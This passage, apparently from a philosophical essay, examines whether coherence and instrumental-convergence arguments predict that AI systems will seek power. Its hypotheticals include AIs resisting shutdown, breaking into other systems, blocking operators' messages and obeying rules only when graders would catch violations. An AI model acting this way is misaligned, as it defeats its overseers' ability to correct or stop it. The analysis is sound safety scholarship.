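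On the first horn, a defender could answer that the real world offers far more options than any Dreamland. An agent that stays free could build its own machine for counting sheep, so its options would include a copy of Dreamland along with everything else, which would reverse the count again. But this answer requires tallying sheep-counting inside Dreamland and sheep-counting outside it as separate outcomes, and it is hard to believe that an AI's willingness to shut down depends on how many ways it could count sheep elsewhere.

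The second horn is more plausible, and Thorstad has considerable sympathy for it. If the system doesn't care which sheep it displays, the ten states always have the same utility and should count as one. The chance that resisting is best then returns to 2/3. But if the system also doesn't care whether the lamp is red or green, those two states count as one too, and the chance is 1/2. To count the states, we need to know which differences between outcomes could matter to the agent, and the structure of the environment doesn't determine that.

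We know, for example, that a system that wants as many paperclips as possible has no use for Dreamland, however many sheep it contains, because none of Dreamland's states contain paperclips. We can apply Bostrom's argument to that system without counting variants.

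## Whether a function that fits any behavior explains or predicts it

We can predict that a paperclip maximizer will stay out of Dreamland because we know what it wants. But to build a utility function from an agent's behavior, we must already know the behavior, so it is fair to ask what the function adds. Moral philosophers, decision theorists and alignment researchers have all objected that such a function is trivial. Moral philosophers mainly object that it explains nothing, while the other two groups object that it rules out no behavior and so can't predict anything either.

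### Gimmicks and fifth wheels

Robert Nozick and others have complained that restating a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes is a gimmick. Suppose Abe asks why he should keep his promise. The answer is that the outcome in which he breaks it ranks lower, and it ranks lower because breaking the promise would be wrong. Hurley's *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* calls a ranking that just copies the original verdicts an explanatory fifth wheel.

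How much this matters depends on why someone wants the ranking. Schroeder calls Portmore's case for consequentializing the intuitive argument, Dreier's the assimilation argument and Lazar's the pragmatic argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the gimmick charge is a problem only for Portmore's. Dreier thinks a theory and its restatement differ no more than 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit, so neither has to explain the other. Lazar uses the restated theory only for calculation and doesn't believe it. Portmore wants people to believe it, so he needs some reason to accept the ranking other than that it gives the right verdicts.

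The philosopher Mark Schroeder has challenged Portmore on what it is for an outcome to be good *relative to* someone. Schroeder understands what it is for an outcome to be good, or good for someone, but not this third notion, so he can't see why anyone should find it appealing to bring such outcomes about. Portmore answers that one outcome ranks above another, relative to an agent, if it is fitting for that agent to prefer it. People already have views about what it is fitting to prefer, and these can differ from their views about what anyone should do. Suppose Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and my child is in the smaller group. Perhaps Sergio ought to save the larger group, but I ought to prefer that he save my child's group.

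A ranking of this kind can also conflict with the theory it is supposed to match. If a theory requires me to turn my daughter in to the police, but it is fitting for me to prefer that I don't, then I must give up one of the two judgments. The ranking is therefore more than a copy of the theory's verdicts. It also means that Portmore can't guarantee a matching ranking for every theory, whereas the defender of the convergence argument needs a function for every goal. Nobody has independent views about whether it is fitting to prefer histories in which a robot twitches once a minute.

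### Which explains which

A related complaint is that the restated theory gets the explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued in the 1920s and 1930s that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because it is wrong to break them. Portmore thinks the badness explains the wrongness, because reasons to act derive from reasons to prefer the outcomes.

Christopher Howard sharpens this complaint with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural reason not to do it is that the sixth person isn't there for others to use. In the restated theory, the reason is instead that you ought to prefer keeping your own hands clean, which Howard finds self-indulgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that both can be true. The respect you owe the victim may explain why you ought to prefer not killing him, and that preference may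 in turn explain why killing him is wrong. The ranking could then be one step in the explanation. But someone who accepts that you owe the victim respect can conclude directly that killing him is wrong, so it is still unclear what the ranking adds.

The order of explanation affects what people would do if they learned something new. Someone might think that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills as much happiness as possible. She would agree with a utilitarian about every act. But if she became convinced that God wills cruelty, she would have to conclude that cruelty is right, and the utilitarian would not. We couldn't predict this difference if we knew only that the two had agreed about every act so far.

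### Recasting maximizers as dutiful

Hurley also argues that one can recast any consequentialist theory as a deontological one, a theory about duties and constraints. The method is much like Dreier's. One treats every consideration that made an outcome better as a reason that makes an *action* better. The agent's duty is then to perform the action that the reasons support most strongly.

We can also recast in terms of duty the AI that wants as much obedience to shutdown requests as possible, whoever obeys. It refused to shut down because staying on had an expected utility of 2.4, against 1 for shutting down. In the recast version, the AI has a duty to do what it has the strongest reason to do, and an expected 2.4 acts of obedience give it a stronger reason than one act does. It still stays on and breaks into three other systems, but now out of duty. Describing this AI as dutiful is no reason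 to find it less worrying, so by the same standard, describing the obedient AI as a maximizer is no reason to find it more worrying. Hurley concludes that such recasting supports neither consequentialism nor its rivals. Dreier accepts the symmetry but prefers the consequentialist form, partly because it makes theories easier to compare.

Schroeder doubts that the consequentialist form is a neutral way to compare theories. His example is a simple theory that Nozick discusses, on which we should maximize the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can outweigh another's loss, while the prohibition just sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Putting both into a single ranking hides the fact that the theory has two parts.

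Combining the two rankings into one makes it hard to notice acts that are wrong even though they lead to better results than the permitted alternatives. Many deontologists would say this of a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. In the combined ranking, the vaccination comes at best just below the least good permitted act, which is also where giving slightly too little to charity would come. Telling the two apart requires going back to the original pair of rankings.

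The same loss could matter for an AI. Suppose one system has a constraint against copying itself to another server, though doing so would greatly advance its other goals. A second system has no such constraint but slightly prefers not to copy itself. Both might rank copying just below every other option, so neither would do it. If later training weakened the constraint, the first system would start copying itself and the second would not. To foresee that, we would need to know how each system came to have its ranking.

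### Maurice's holidays

In decision theory, the dispute is over what could count as inconsistent preferences. On a view named after David Hume, no preference is irrational by itself, but a set of preferences can be irrational if they don't fit together. The standard example is preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) hopes that decision theory can supply a large part of such an account of practical rationality. John Broome argued in 1991 that it can't, using the example of a man called Maurice.

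| Maurice can choose | He picks |
|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome |
| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering |

Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying home, and staying home to Rome. If there are only three outcomes, no utility function fits these preferences. Maurice can explain, however, that staying home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Counting these as two different ways of staying home gives four outcomes. A utility function then fits all three choices if it assigns 3 to staying home after turning down Rome, 2 to Rome, 1 to mountaineering, and 0 to staying home after turning down mountaineering.

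This is fine individuation, which means counting outcomes as different whenever they differ in any respect, including how they came about. It seems reasonable for Maurice, who has a reason for the distinction, but Broome worries that it also works for someone who has none. If we distinguish every option by the alternatives it was offered against, we can give 1 to whatever Maurice picked and 0 to whatever he turned down, much as Dietrich and List could fit a ranking to any moral verdicts. The rule against circular preferences then excludes nothing, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

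Dreier goes further, arguing that no series of actual choices can show that someone's preferences are circular if options count as different whenever they come at different times or with different alternatives. Suppose someone picks X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y are then different options, so the choices don't form a circle.

Fine individuation also takes away most of what makes a utility function useful. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and ten numbers determine what an agent would choose from every pair. They also determine its choices among unlimited numbers of gambles over those outcomes. So after observing a few choices, we can often predict others. For example, if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, we can predict that it will choose A over C. But if each outcome appears in only one pair, the 45 pairs contain 90 outcomes, so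 we need 90 numbers to record 45 choices, and observing one choice doesn't help us predict another.

### When two outcomes count as different

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out two ways Broome considered to avoid the emptiness problem. The first, a principle of individuation, counts two outcomes as different exactly when some difference between them would justify a preference. The second lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but requires an agent to be indifferent between two outcomes if nothing about them makes a preference rational. If it isn't rational for Maurice to mind looking like a coward, the first approach counts his two ways of staying home as one outcome, so his preferences are circular after all. The second counts them as two outcomes but requires him to value them equally.

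Either proposal would change the count of outcomes in the power-seeking theorems. In the lamp example, the obedient system had four action-observation histories in which it complied, and these differed only in which disconnected buttons it pressed afterwards. If it isn't rational to care about which disconnected buttons are pressed, those four histories count as one outcome. The four histories after resisting also differ in the lamp's colors, so if it is rational to care about color, they still count as four, and the chance that resisting is best rises from 1/2 to 4/5. If it isn't rational to care about color either, each side has one outcome, and the chance returns to 1/2.

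Abe's constraint does fairly well on this test, because most people think it is rational to care whether one has broken a promise. The pattern of twitching once a minute fails it. Broome's principle could therefore give us a class of utility functions that is wide enough for ordinary moral constraints and still excludes many arbitrary patterns. The principle is less useful for predicting what AI systems will do, because it concerns what it is rational to care about. An AI might care about the disconnected buttons even if it has no good reason to, and its behavior would depend on what it does care about.

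Broome concludes instead that Hume's view fails, because saying that some differences can't justify a preference means giving up the claim that any consistent set of preferences is rational. Dreier tries to rescue Hume's view by asking Maurice about a choice that nobody could offer him, between going mountaineering and staying home having turned down Rome. If he prefers to stay home, then what he turned down matters to him, and his three choices are consistent by his own standards. If he hadn't noticed that his choices form a circle, or doesn't care what he turned down, they are irrational.

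Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice but for a different reason. Going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices seem as reasonable as his, yet nothing in her story suggests that she would rather stay home than go skiing in the mountains, whatever the alternative to staying home was, so she fails the test. We could ask her a question about Rome instead, but we need to know what she cares about to choose the right question. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description of the options that includes everything relevant to the agent, and can't be used to check whether that description is right.

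### The customer who likes to see the waiter run

Alignment researchers came to the same problem through money pumps. Suppose a restaurant customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay a cent for each improvement. Starting with a mushroom pizza, she pays a cent to swap it for pineapple, another to get onion, and a third to get mushroom again. She ends up with the pizza she started with and three cents less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped popularize such examples among people who work on AI risk, uses them to argue that agents that don't want to waste their resources will end up choosing as if they had a consistent utility function.

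This is a coherence argument, which says that an agent that doesn't maximize some expected utility will do worse by its own preferences. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes how people go from this argument to worrying about AI. If we could spot a wasteful pattern in the choices of an agent much smarter than us, the agent could spot it too, and would presumably correct it unless that wasn't worth the effort. So the agent will look to us as if it maximizes expected utility, and many people think expected utility maximizers are dangerous.

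The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replies with the example of a customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. She pays three cents for three trips and considers that a bargain. Her preferences aren't circular if we rank whole histories, because she ranks an evening with three trips above an evening with none. Her defense is the same as Maurice's, and we can't refute it by watching her swap pizzas.

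Shah's general conclusion, that any behavior maximizes some utility function over histories, applies to her too. Richard Ngo discussed the disagreement in a 2019 post, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, and found Shah broadly right, although he thought the issue was more complicated than Shah had presented it.

Shah also gives a simpler reason to doubt that coherence implies danger. If powerful AI would be dangerous in our world, it would presumably also be dangerous in a world without chance that it could predict exactly. In that world, the axioms of expected utility require hardly anything except that the AI's preferences don't run in a circle. It would be very strange if we could infer from this alone that the AI will take over the world.

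Defenders of coherence arguments can answer that they never claimed this. On one reading of Yudkowsky, he assumes that an agent has goals about outcomes and argues that it should then maximize expected utility. The pizza example works under that assumption, since a customer who cares only about which pizza she eats has wasted three cents. The assumption needs separate support, perhaps from how training selects for results.

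One critic of Shah's post argued similarly that we can use coherence arguments to draw some conclusions about how an *E. coli* cell should swim, because it has limited energy and needs to find food. Shah agreed that we can conclude a good deal about how an agent will behave if we assume that it has limited resources, cares about what it can get with them, and doesn't care how it uses them. But the third assumption excludes the customer who likes to see the waiter run, and it would also exclude Abe, who cares a great deal about how he gets things. The coherence argument's predictions therefore depend on an assumption that agents with non-promotional goals don't meet.

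### What the axioms do exclude

It would be too quick to conclude that the axioms are completely empty. Shah grants that maximizing expected utility is a real restriction once we specify what an agent would do in situations that don't arise. Gambles show this most clearly. Take the system that receives two requests to pause, and consider three of its possible histories:

- A: it obeys both requests.
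- B: it obeys only the first.
- C: it refuses both.

Suppose the system prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. No utility function over histories fits these preferences. The preference between the coin tosses requires ½U(B) + ½U(C) > ½U(A) + ½U(C), and therefore U(B) > U(A), but preferring A to B requires U(A) > U(B). These preferences violate one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility in the 1940s.

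This limit has less effect than it may seem to, for two reasons. The first is that it depends on A being the same outcome with and without the coin toss. If the history records the toss, then obeying twice after a toss is a different history from obeying twice without one, and the system can value them differently, as Maurice did with his two ways of staying home. The outcomes stay the same only if the resulting history doesn't record the choice, and no operator could offer the system such a choice. Dreier calls such preferences impractical, because no possible behavior could reveal them. A policy also covers situations that never arise, but Shah's function fits those parts of the policy too, as long as it prescribes one act after each history. The axioms exclude something only when the same outcome appears in several choices.

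The other reason is that the excluded patterns have no particular connection with power. The system passes the test if it assigns utility 2 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C and chooses between gambles accordingly. It also passes if it reverses these numbers and refuses every request it can. The axioms require its preferences between gambles to match its preferences between histories, whichever histories it prefers.

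### A maximizer that ignores improvements

*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, casts doubt on another part of the argument, the idea that maximizing expected utility protects an agent from making choices that are worse by its own preferences. The post concerns the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. One act strictly dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better throughout some event with positive probability. The post proves that an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms will sometimes be indifferent between two such acts, even though it seems obvious that the agent should prefer the dominating one.

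This happens because Savage allows infinitely many states and gives every set of them a probability. His axioms then imply that each single state has a probability of zero, and that an event with a positive probability can consist of infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that each have a probability of zero. Suppose E is such an event, with a probability of 1/2, and a bonus pays 1/n dollars if the true state is in piece n. For simplicity, each dollar is worth one unit of utility. We can ignore the first 99 pieces, since together they have a probability of zero. In the rest of E, the bonus is at most 1/100 of a dollar, so its expected value is at most 1/200. If we ignore the first 999 pieces instead, its expected value is at most 1/2,000. This limit approaches zero as we ignore more pieces, so the bonus has an expected value of zero, and the agent doesn't care whether it gets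 the bonus, even though it pays something in every state in E.

*Savage Without Monotonicity*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes the same failure. When there are too many states to put in a numbered list, the proof also needs an extra axiom of set theory. The failure doesn't occur in ordinary probability theory, where any numbered list of sets with zero probability has a combined probability of zero, but some sets of states then can't have a probability. In reply to a comment, the post's author agreed that the result doesn't apply in ordinary probability theory.

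The post describes its mathematics as precise and its lessons for alignment as speculative, which seems right. A computer with finite memory will never face the infinite series of prizes that the proof requires, and being indifferent to an improvement is different from paying three cents for nothing. Still, the result refutes the unconditional claim that any agent satisfying Savage's axioms is safe from dominated choices. Shah argues against a different claim. He accepts for the sake of argument that smart agents will look like maximizers, but denies that we can infer from this what they want.

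### Describing choices and computing them

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that some ways of defining an AI's preferences would also give preferences to a thermostat or a rock. We can write a utility function for a thermostat that assigns 1 to each minute in which it heats a cold room or leaves a warm one alone, and 0 to any other minute. The function correctly describes what the thermostat does. Nobody concludes from this that the thermostat will guard its power supply, because the thermostat doesn't use the function for anything.

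Other agents might actually choose by such a function. They would predict the histories that each act could lead to, work out the utility of each history, and pick the act with the highest expected utility. If we know that an agent works like this, we can use its function to predict what it will do with options that nobody has tested. Suppose an AI chooses by the function that subtracts a point for each shutdown request the AI refuses, and it discovers that it can block the operator's messages. It can't refuse a request that never arrives, so blocking the messages scores 0, the same as waiting for a request and obeying it. We can predict that this function won't stop the AI from blocking the messages, and that any other goal it has may determine whether it does so. A system with a fixed routine for shutting down on request would never consider the option, although the same function could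 describe its behavior so far.

The effect of a mistake in the function also depends on whether the function scores each history separately or uses general concepts. Shah imagines a utility function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. At worst, he stubs his toe. But an agent can't compute with a separate entry for every possible history, so it would have to use general concepts, such as what counts as a request. If it has one of these slightly wrong, the mistake affects every history to which the concept applies. An agent that searches for the highest score may then find the cases in which the mistake raises its score. For example, if it counts only typed requests as requests, it may unplug the keyboard.

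An AI that has obeyed 100 shutdown requests might be following a fixed routine, making a calculation that favors obedience, or making one that will favor refusing the 101st request. We can write a utility function over histories for each possibility, and all three functions give the first 100 choices the highest possible score. To tell the possibilities apart, we would have to test the AI in situations where they lead to different choices, or find out how it chooses.

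## Which added assumptions would restore the convergence result

Nobody has built the AI systems that matter most for this dispute, so nobody can test them. The convergence argument was supposed to let us predict something about them anyway. For that, its defenders need a premise about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have, and that premise should not exclude goals like Abe's just by assumption.

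### Training that grades results

In a 2026 comment under Shah's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Shah had missed how the coherence argument works in practice. One could defend an agent with circular preferences, as Byrnes defended the restaurant customer, by supposing that it likes histories with circular trades. Yudkowsky replied that training would remove such a preference, because almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will give low grades to circular strategies. He added that evolution did much the same to animals. He thinks this is why OpenAI's models were coherent enough to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026, when they broke out of a cybersecurity test (Booth 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

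A reply in the same thread accepted that training could have this effect, but held that the case for power-seeking needs both a reason to think the agent's goals are about outcomes and an argument that a very capable agent with such goals will seek power. Coherence bears only on the second part. An agent that wants to ignore all planning and act at random can do so perfectly without taking over anything.

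The commenter agreed that training might supply the first part, especially when a model is rewarded for passing automatic checks such as software tests. The commenter expects powerful AI systems to care almost only about outcomes, but thinks the lack of a proof leaves an important opening for alignment research. *Foom & Doom 2*, a post that is pessimistic about technical alignment, also lists consequentialist preferences among three apparent disagreements with Yudkowsky, so people who worry a great deal about AI can still dispute this premise.

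Grading by results removes a preference only if acting on it lowers the grade. Suppose a system trains on 1,000 tasks, and 20 of them offer a shortcut that breaks a rule, such as opening an answer file it was told to leave alone. The system always succeeds on these 20 tasks if it takes the shortcut, and half the time if it doesn't, so a system that keeps the rule completes 10 fewer tasks on average. Training on results alone therefore works against the rule, but only on those 20 tasks. If no task offered a shortcut, keeping or dropping the rule would not change the grade.

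Developers can also grade a system's conduct. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point, and graders catch 20 percent of violations and subtract c points for each. On the 20 tasks, breaking the rule earns 1 − 0.2c on average and keeping it earns 0.5, so training favors keeping it if c is greater than 2.5. But a system that can tell when graders will catch a violation does better than one that always breaks the rule or always keeps it. It breaks the rule only in the other 80 percent of cases, so its expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. This kind of training is therefore compatible with a constraint, but also with a goal that leads the system to keep the rule only when graders would catch a violation.

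Competition also selects for results. One commenter imagined a classroom with a pretend stock market, where the students don't care about their play money and only want prices to match numbers they find funny. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone replied that these students would soon run out of money, and traders with coherent strategies would then dominate the market.

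That seems right about students who throw their money away, but a trader who refuses to use inside information isn't throwing money away. She earns less than she could, and others may grow richer than she does, but nobody can drain her account by trading with her in circles. Competition therefore puts much less pressure on her to give up her constraint than it puts on people to give up circular preferences, and none if regulators reliably ban insider traders.

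Convergence also depends on which results a trained system will pursue. One commenter pointed out that chess programs became superhuman without ever shutting down other programs to free up memory. Another described how a program that learns could come to do this by accident. Searching very widely early in a game could use up the computer's memory, the operating system might then close other programs, and the freed memory would improve the search later in the game. Training would reinforce the early wide search, even though the program had no representation of other programs. In this hypothetical case, selection favors gaining resources in a system that has no goal of gaining them. Whether it could happen depends on how the computer manages memory, which can't be determined from a utility function.

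Suppose the premise is true in its strongest form, and advanced AI systems care only about final states. In the lamp example, their utility functions would then depend only on the last color, and resisting shutdown was best for two out of three random functions of that kind. To make a stronger prediction, we also have to know which states the systems care about.

### Agents that already have some goals

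In a 2021 post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that an agent with some goals will tend to pursue them more and more consistently. She doesn't assume that training grades only results. Shah had shown that every pattern of behavior fits some utility function. Grace replies that although this means coherence rules out no pattern, it could still make some patterns much more likely than others.

She also argues that a utility function that fits an agent's behavior may not match what is going on inside the agent. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the time together. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

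Grace's example of an incoherent AI is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes that the upgrade was for. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Its developers have a similar reason to fix it, and less wasteful assistants have an advantage over it.

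Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. If an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls, it will more likely settle on a price of 12 than on wanting one particular sequence of trades or a ride on a dolphin. It ends up much as it was but wastes less, so few agents would turn into the twitching robot this way. Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

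This pressure need not act on non-promotional goals at all. Grace grants that an agent may value red balls at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and 10 on other days without being incoherent, so it has no obvious internal reason to change. Its owner might have a reason to change it, on finding that it gave 15 blue balls on a Tuesday for a red ball the owner wouldn't have given 13 for. An AI that consistently obeys shutdown requests likewise has no obvious internal reason to change.

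Abe is more exposed, because his ranking on Monday gave him a reason to hide his car keys and make himself break Tuesday's promise. He could resolve the conflict by minimizing his broken promises over his whole life, which would make control over his future valuable. Or he could adopt the permanent function that subtracts a point for each breach he could have avoided at the time. Under that function alone, he would gain nothing by hiding the keys, and he would keep his constraint. Either change would make him coherent, so we can't infer from a push toward coherence which he would choose.

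Shah replied under the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts post that he didn't dispute the argument for agents that already care about something simple. He objected to inferring from an agent's intelligence that it cares about anything. In 2021 he thought it questionable whether the language model GPT-3 cared about things, and plausible that even a superintelligent expert system would not. Grace then distinguished weakly having goals, where outcomes sometimes affect an agent's decisions, from strongly having them, where the agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence could move an agent from weakly to strongly having goals, though he didn't know how strong the effect was. Grace's later summary, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, accordingly grants that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

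A commenter on Shah's original post conjectured, more boldly, that the goal-directed part of an AI would tend to purge the rest. Shah thought this sounded right, but that proving it would require an assumption about what the rest was like. For example, if the rest includes a constraint against the system rewriting its own goals, the goal-directed part may never be able to purge it.

Richard Ngo's objection to Grace was more basic. Characters in video games have health points and die when their points reach zero, and you could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Ngo thinks expected utility is like health points in this respect. Nobody has explained what it would mean for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer, so he doesn't understand the claim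 that agents with weak goals have reason to become maximizers, rather than rejecting it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that health points would be very useful to real doctors if, say, a bullet in the thigh took five points from every patient. Doctors could use the points to decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said that a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would be neglecting cells and metabolism. A concept that helps doctors compare patients can thus be useless for understanding an organ. To tell whether the obedient AI is following a fixed routine or doing a calculation, we need to understand how it works, as we would with an organ.

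### Whether goals about results are simpler

Another way to narrow the set of utility functions is to assume that an AI's goal must be simple, as Shah did for agents with explicitly represented utility functions. A co-author of the reward-modeling paper made the related argument in the comments that an effectively random policy over histories would require a lookup table larger than the physical universe. Just 300 yes-or-no observations allow about 2 × 10^90 possible histories, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

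So a real agent must treat large groups of histories alike. One natural way to do that is to look only at the states they lead to, but there are others. Shah replied that one could still build the randomly twitching robot, and it takes only a few words to specify an agent that always picks the action starting with "A".

"Never lie" is short too. Compare two ways of scoring a history:

- Own lies: −(the number of lies that I tell and could have avoided telling at the time).
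- All lies: −(the number of lies that anyone tells).

The first score is for a strict constraint and the second is for a promotional goal. Both use the concept of a lie, which would probably take up most of either description, but the constraint needs an extra clause about what the agent could have avoided. If each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability and the clause adds three bits, the promotional goal is eight times as likely. This gap is small, and it depends on the language used for the descriptions. The constraint would be shorter in a language with a single short symbol for "avoidable act of mine" and a long expression for "everyone".

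The promotional goal also takes more work to apply. An agent can avoid lying by comparing the sentence it is about to produce with what it believes, but to minimize everyone's lies it has to predict what other people will say, perhaps for years, and how each of its own acts would affect that. If training favors goals that take less computation, it may favor the constraint against lying.

Simplicity is a stronger argument against constraints that are added to another goal. "Make paperclips and never lie" must be longer than "make paperclips", because it includes that goal and adds a clause. If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the longer goal starts out about a million times less likely. But this comparison matters only if both goals fit the training. If training has repeatedly penalized lies that would have led to more paperclips, "make paperclips" doesn't fit, however short it is.

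The co-author also recalled Yudkowsky's analogy of an agent that seems to understand mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. The analogy is meant to show that some exceptions are hard to build into an otherwise capable mind. Shah answered that an AI's beliefs would probably be as logically coherent as ours, but that this is quite different from having a goal. He seems right about lying. Believing that 2 + 2 = 5 conflicts with the rest of arithmetic, but refusing to lie doesn't conflict with any fact, though it may get in the way of other things the agent wants.

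### How likely each goal is

Turner and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, most permuted variants of a utility function favor keeping options open. Thorstad objects that we can't tell how an agent will act from facts about these variants. The agent has only one utility function, and the variants are ones it might have had. To predict its behavior from how many variants favor keeping options open, we need to assume something about how likely each variant is.

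Assuming that the probabilities are equal, or not too unequal, would restore the convergence result. In the lamp example, the obedient AI's function over observation histories has five variants. Complying is best under one of them, and resisting is best under the other four. If the complying variant is r times as likely as each of the others, the chance that resisting is best is 4/(4 + r). With ten later choices instead of two, the chance is 1,024/(1,024 + r).

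| Probability of the complying variant, relative to each other variant | Two later choices | Ten later choices |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 80% | 99.9% |
| 36 times as high | 10% | 96.6% |
| 9,216 times as high | 0.04% | 10% |

A larger count can therefore outweigh a larger bias toward obedience. But the bias could be very large, since developers are trying to produce obedient systems rather than choosing utility functions at random.

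Weighting goals by simplicity can also cancel the numerical advantage of goals that favor power. Suppose again that each extra bit halves a goal's probability. Wanting to see one particular sequence of ten colors takes about ten more bits to describe than wanting the lamp to stay dark, because the description has to specify red or green ten times. Each such goal is then about 1,024 times less likely than wanting darkness, but there are 1,024 of them, so together they are about as likely as wanting darkness. The chance of resisting therefore drops from 99.9 percent to about half. (It would be somewhat higher in practice, because a few sequences, such as all red, have short descriptions.) Someone who uses simplicity to exclude strange goals can't also rely on the large number of strange goals that favor power.

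One can assume more about the goal itself instead of counting functions. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an earlier paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, takes this approach. In its model, if extra resources would let an agent achieve strictly higher utility, every optimal strategy uses extra resources. An agent that is indifferent to what happens in some region will use up the resources there to improve things elsewhere, even if people live in that region. Extra resources would raise the utility of an agent that wants paperclips, but not of one that cares only about obeying the present request, so the result doesn't apply to the second agent.

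In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow asks what follows if an agent's desires are random. He finds that a rational agent is then more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. He doesn't find such a bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's fears about superintelligence weakly at best.

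The bias against chance is less obvious than the other two. It arises because an average of two random numbers is usually less extreme than a single one. Suppose one act leads to one outcome for sure, each of two other acts leads to a coin toss between two further outcomes, and the utilities of all five outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell curve. The sure act is then the best of the three about 37 percent of the time, against about 32 percent for each of the others. It is also more likely than either of them to be the worst.

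This effect is small and doesn't always favor power. Taking control of the lamp might reduce what the system leaves to chance, but so might shutting down, if the lamp is then certain to stay dark. The bias toward having more choices later supports resistance more clearly, but it depends on which choices lead to different outcomes, which was the difficulty with Dreamland.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds some truth in the thesis that power is useful for many goals, but doubts how much it helps us predict. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. For example, if an AI can control either a lamp or a door, the lamp gives it more useful power if it cares about light, but the door does if it cares about who enters the building.

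The problem shrinks as one option comes to include everything the others offer. An AI that could control the lamp, the door and everything else could satisfy either goal. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This exception is important because people who worry about superintelligence have such agents in mind. But it still concerns what an agent could bring about with power. If Abe had to break a promise today to get absolute control over the world next week, that control would not help him keep the promise.

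### Training as a process that developers can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't require an agent to maximize anything, so it can also apply to a whole training process that developers redirect by changing the reward. Suppose each reward that produces a system that shuts down can be matched with several rewards that produce systems that stay on, with none of them counted twice. Then most rewards produce systems that stay on, whether or not those systems pursue reward.

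This theorem fits real training better than one about optimal policies, because developers use the same methods to train systems for very different tasks, and the resulting systems are rarely optimal. But developers choose their settings for a reason. If they can redirect training from one result to another, they may also be able to direct it toward obedience, and the theorem doesn't establish how often they will try or succeed. It implies that if developers chose settings without regard to power, most settings could turn out badly.

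In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner later criticized the assumption, common among readers, that a trained system will adopt reward as its goal. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led the system to earn it. Suppose developers reward a household robot whenever it puts away a toy. The robot might come to want tidy rooms, or as many toys in boxes as possible, or just to put away a toy when it sees one. The same reward could produce any of these goals, and the last is non-promotional.

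If that is right, we can't turn a probability distribution over reward functions into one over the goals of trained systems without knowing how training turns rewards into goals. This weakens the argument from counting reward functions, but it doesn't show that the resulting goals are safe, since the robot that wants as many toys in boxes as possible has a reason to buy more toys.

### Utility functions that predict behavior

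We could also stop asking which goals are likely in advance, and count a utility function as an agent's goal only if it helps predict what the agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues (2024), proposes such a test. For a given utility function U, they consider agents that tend to choose acts with higher expected utility but are otherwise as random as possible. They then compare how well the best model of this kind predicts the real agent with how well a uniform guess does:

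MEG(U) = the maximum over β of the expected sum, over all choices, of [log p_β(a) − log(1/n)].

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Here a is the act the agent chose, n is the number of acts available, and p_β(a) is the probability the model assigned to that act. The number β sets how reliably the model picks the better acts, and at β = 0 it gives every act the same probability.

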